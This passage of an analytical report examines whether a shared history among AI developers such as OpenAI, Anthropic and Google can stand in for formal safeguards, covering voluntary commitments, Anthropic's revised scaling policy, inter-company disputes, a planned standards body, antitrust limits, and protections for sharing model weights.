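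Prior ties in alliance research usually involve firms that contributed something valuable to a shared project and could have been cheated. Of the ties between AI developers, only the two-way exchanges fit that description. The 2025 tests are the clearest case, because we know who the partners were and what each did. The information-sharing agreement probably qualifies for some pairs of members, but the Forum has not published enough detail to say which.

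| Kind of tie | Tie | What the companies gave each other | Penalty | What a partner could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel promises to a government | White House commitments, 2023 | Nothing | None in the text | Nothing |
| Parallel promises to a government | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nothing beyond what they published | None in the text | Nothing confidential |
| Membership of a common body | Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Expertise and staff time | None in the founding announcement | Very little |
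| Two-way exchange of something valuable | Information-sharing agreement, since 2025 | Jailbreaks, threats and signs of dangerous capabilities | None in the Forum's announcements | Unfixed flaws and clues to a company's progress |
| Two-way exchange of something valuable | OpenAI and Anthropic tests, 2025 | Access with fewer safeguards, and test results | None announced, but either could end access | Model outputs and newly found weaknesses |

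## Whether AI developers' shared history can stand in for formal safeguards

AI developers' shared history could reduce their need for formal safeguards if it had given them a sense of obligation to each other, future dealings worth protecting, or knowledge of how rivals behave when they could cheat. The evidence on all three is mostly discouraging. The companies have only partly kept their public promises, and they may value a lead in the AI race more than continued cooperation. Their joint safety work has also given them few chances to learn how rivals handle secrets.

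### Promises kept and withdrawn

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023, as well as Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

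The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

This gap does not show that belonging to the Forum makes companies keep their promises. The Forum admits only companies with a track record of safety, and several of the other ten hardly develop models, so some of the promises did not suit them. Membership also helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point adds only about 3 percentage points to a company's score, and the gap is 34.

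For a company considering giving a rival its technology, the most relevant promise is the one to protect model weights. The companies scored lowest on this promise, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none earned all three points.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so some may have been doing more than they published, but a rival could not rely on protections it didn't know about.

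The companies have since published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that these "have weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its well-known promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons, from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

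People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

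The episode is evidence against relying on a sense of obligation. If Anthropic had felt bound by its promise, it should have kept it even if doing so hurt the company. Instead, it withdrew the promise before any such harm occurred, writing that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund think that admitting this was better than keeping a commitment it would not follow. They may be right, but a partner would still have learned that the promise depended on what other companies did.

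Anthropic has shown some restraint since then. In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this wording. In November, its chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). So a company may hold back without having promised to, but a partner cannot rely on that when making plans.

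### Future dealings against a lead in the race

Even if AI developers feel no obligation to each other, they may still cooperate because cheating would lose them valuable future dealings. They benefit from common standards and from each other's warnings about attacks. They also share an interest in avoiding an accident that would damage the whole industry. But the lead a company could gain by cheating might be worth far more than these benefits.

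Suppose two developers each gain $100 million a year from working together. At the discount factor of 0.75 used earlier, a developer that cheated would lose future dealings worth $300 million. That is enough to stop one of them from publicising the other's unfixed jailbreak to win $20 million of business, but not enough to protect a training method that would bring a lead worth $2 billion. If there were also a 50% chance each year that the relationship would end, the discount factor would halve to 0.375 and each developer's future dealings would be worth only $60 million.

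Nobody has published real figures for these quantities, but Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy suggest that it considers falling behind very damaging. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress.

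Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to that proposal, which suggests the companies see some benefit in joint restraint. But Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown that applied to everyone might have preserved its lead, so self-interest could explain its position as well as concern about safety.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safety and delay its own models until it can. If it is clearly in the lead, it will also delay as needed to contain the risk, but only while the lead lasts.

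These promises resemble a relational contract but are harder to trigger. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all five met it would be only 59%. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies.

### What companies learn from testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic learned from the 2025 tests how capable each other's safety researchers were. They learned much less about how the other would treat a secret, because neither gave the other its weights or an unreleased model.

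In the earlier example, unreliable partners cheated half the time, so three clean alliances raised the probability that a partner was reliable from 70% to 95%. In a test of public models, an unreliable company has little to steal and knows that both sides will publish their results. If it behaved well in 95% of such tests, one clean test would raise the probability from 70% to only 71%, and three to only 73%.

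The dispute over Claude in the same summer is more informative because it concerned what a rival did with access it already had. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic acted after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to test GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

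Anthropic called OpenAI's use a direct violation of its terms and cut off access. OpenAI described the use as "industry standard" and said the decision was disappointing, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The two companies seem to have disagreed more about what the terms allowed than about what happened. An engineer could use the same prompts to compare two models' answers for safety or to look for ways to improve a product. A clause naming the team, the purpose and the permitted uses of the results would have made it easier to tell whether anyone had cheated, though it would not have made cheating impossible.

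A dispute in September 2026 shows how much harder it is to protect an idea. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

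The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how difficult misuse can be to detect, because a finished proof looks much the same whether its method came from a rival or from independent work. If agents can turn a promising idea into a result within days, a company might also exploit a hint before its partner had reason to suspect a leak. No known agreement between the two companies covered the disputed work, so the dispute does not show that either broke one.

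### The planned Standards Authority

During these disputes, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a more formal institution, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that month that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all favoured outside testing and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems.

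OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had begun talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination that month (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

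The three companies had first wanted the government to take part. Stan reports that the plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration. Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a new regulator. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

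Li's account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, gives the Authority four main tasks:

- support tests by third parties before a company deploys a model
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some tests, but several members doubted it had enough resources. The group also had not decided who could join, and the Authority's enforcement powers remained unclear. The Authority's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

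Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Others fear that the standards will make it harder for new companies to compete. Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. These objections are compatible, because a body run by the largest companies could be too strict with newcomers and too lenient with its founders.

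In late September, the three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). By early December, they did not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

### Whether the Authority counts against substitution

These companies are planning an institution that is more formal than the Forum. This is weak evidence against the idea that a shared past replaces formal safeguards, because if it did, we might expect the companies to need fewer institutions as they work together more.

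The Authority would mostly protect people outside the three companies. Rules for testing and incident reports could reassure customers and governments, but trust between OpenAI and Anthropic gives them no reason to worry less. None of the Authority's reported tasks would stop one company from misusing another's secrets. The Authority would also give no company a share in another's profits, so it would not work like an equity safeguard.

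Coordination is another plausible explanation. The companies have found that broad promises are hard to apply, and one of the Authority's tasks would be to turn them into specific standards. In other industries, firms that had partnered before often wrote more technical detail and contingency planning into their contracts for a similar reason. Anthropic (2026) describes learning such a lesson from its own policy, when its models sometimes clearly came close to a capability threshold but no one could establish whether they had passed it.

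Shared history is also a poor explanation for who is taking part. Microsoft founded the Forum with the three companies, and Meta has belonged to it since 2024, but neither is among the Authority's reported organisers. Differences in the companies' interests probably matter more.

The rules the companies adopt for dealing with each other would be better evidence. Letting a familiar rival test an unreleased model under lighter confidentiality terms than a new rival would support the idea that shared history can replace formal safeguards, while demanding the same protections from both would count against it.

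### Differences from ordinary alliances

Much of the research on trust concerns buyers and suppliers, who usually do not sell to the same customers. AI developers compete directly, so anything that leaks to a partner also leaks to a rival. The three companies behind the Authority form only three pairs. In one pair, Google owns a stake in Anthropic, so it has a financial reason not to harm Anthropic, whatever their history. A statistical study of so few pairs could not separate the effect of trust from that of ownership.

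A company with few rivals also loses more by ending a relationship with one of them. A car maker that distrusts a supplier can often find another, but if only Anthropic has found a flaw, no other company can tell OpenAI about it. Threats to leave are therefore less credible, although the dispute over Claude shows that companies sometimes carry them out.

Withholding information is also harder to punish in a group than in a research alliance between two partners. If one of the Forum's six members withholds what it knows about jailbreaks, the others could stop sharing altogether, but that would also punish the members who contributed. They could instead exclude the offender, if they could identify it and agree on what it had done.

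In any case, antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to. Anthropic has raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development, but antitrust law might prevent one (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Developers that agree to delay their products are restricting competition, even if they do it for safety. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is much less likely to raise antitrust problems, which may be why OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its current safety work.

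*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to arrange a pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, all hire the same auditor and pause if any model failed its tests, or be required by law to pause. The paper describes the idea as promising but identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Replacing a written agreement with trust would not remove that obstacle, because US antitrust law also covers unwritten agreements. Companies may even need more formal arrangements than they would otherwise choose, to show that their cooperation was limited to safety.

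The biggest difference between ordinary research alliances and those between AI developers is who bears the harm. In an ordinary alliance, a firm that drops a safeguard mostly risks its own technology, so it has a reason to weigh the risk carefully. If an AI developer lets a partner mishandle a dangerous model, the victims may be people who had no part in the decision. Two developers could therefore have good reasons to trust each other and still protect the public too little.

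### Testing public models and sharing unreleased weights

These differences matter more when misuse would cost more. Suppose one developer lets another test a model that is already public, and misuse would cost the owner $5 million. In a second exchange, the owner hands over the weights of an unreleased model, and misuse would cost it $5 billion. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier learning example, in which a stranger has a 15% chance of misconduct. The dollar figures are invented, but the difference in scale is plausible.

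| | Testing a public model | Sharing unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the partner receives | Answers to its prompts | A copy it can run, study and alter |
| Whether the owner can take it back | It can end access at any time | It cannot be sure of recovering every copy |
| Whether the owner would notice misuse | Often, from records of use | Perhaps never |
| Who could suffer | Mainly the owner | The owner and the public |
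| Expected loss with a stranger | $0.75 million | $750 million |
| Expected loss after three clean alliances | $0.13 million | $127 million |

Three clean alliances cut the expected loss by the same proportion in both cases, but sharing weights with an old partner remains far riskier than testing a public model with a stranger. On these assumptions, it would take 11 clean alliances, each giving the partner a real chance to cheat, to bring the expected loss from sharing weights below $0.75 million. If the three earlier alliances were only tests of public models, in which unreliable companies nearly always behave well, the expected loss would still be about $670 million.

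For tests of public models, a short contract should be enough, without shared ownership or a joint board. It should specify who may have access, what they may do with the results, and when the owner may end that access. The companies should also agree on a timetable and give each other a chance to correct mistakes before publication. Evidence from other industries suggests that even friendly partners benefit from this kind of detail, and the dispute over Claude shows what can happen when partners disagree about permitted uses.

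A good history between AI developers does not replace formal protection for unreleased model weights. The best safeguard is not to hand over a copy. The owner can instead let named testers from the other company work on its own secure computers, record all their activity, and have an independent party check the records. The contract should include penalties for misuse, although penalties cannot undo a leak. The evidence that past partners use fewer monitoring clauses is thin and does not justify omitting those clauses here.

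The companies should not decide on these protections alone. Suppose that misuse of the weights would cost the owner $5 billion and the public another $20 billion. After three clean alliances, the owner would pay up to $127 million for a safeguard that prevented it, but the safeguard would be worth about $635 million to the owner and the public together. An outside authority could require a safeguard that costs more than the owner would pay. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also rely on formal rules rather than familiarity. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". That suggestion concerns catastrophic harm, but a rival under the same regime could still copy the model for commercial gain.

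Shared ownership makes sense only if two developers want to build a model together and need to share its weights for years. A joint venture could then employ the staff, control the computers and give both companies a reason to protect the model's value. A minority stake would be a poor substitute because the investor might have no control over who can copy the weights. A joint venture would not stop an outsider from stealing the model, and it could face an antitrust challenge since its owners are rivals.
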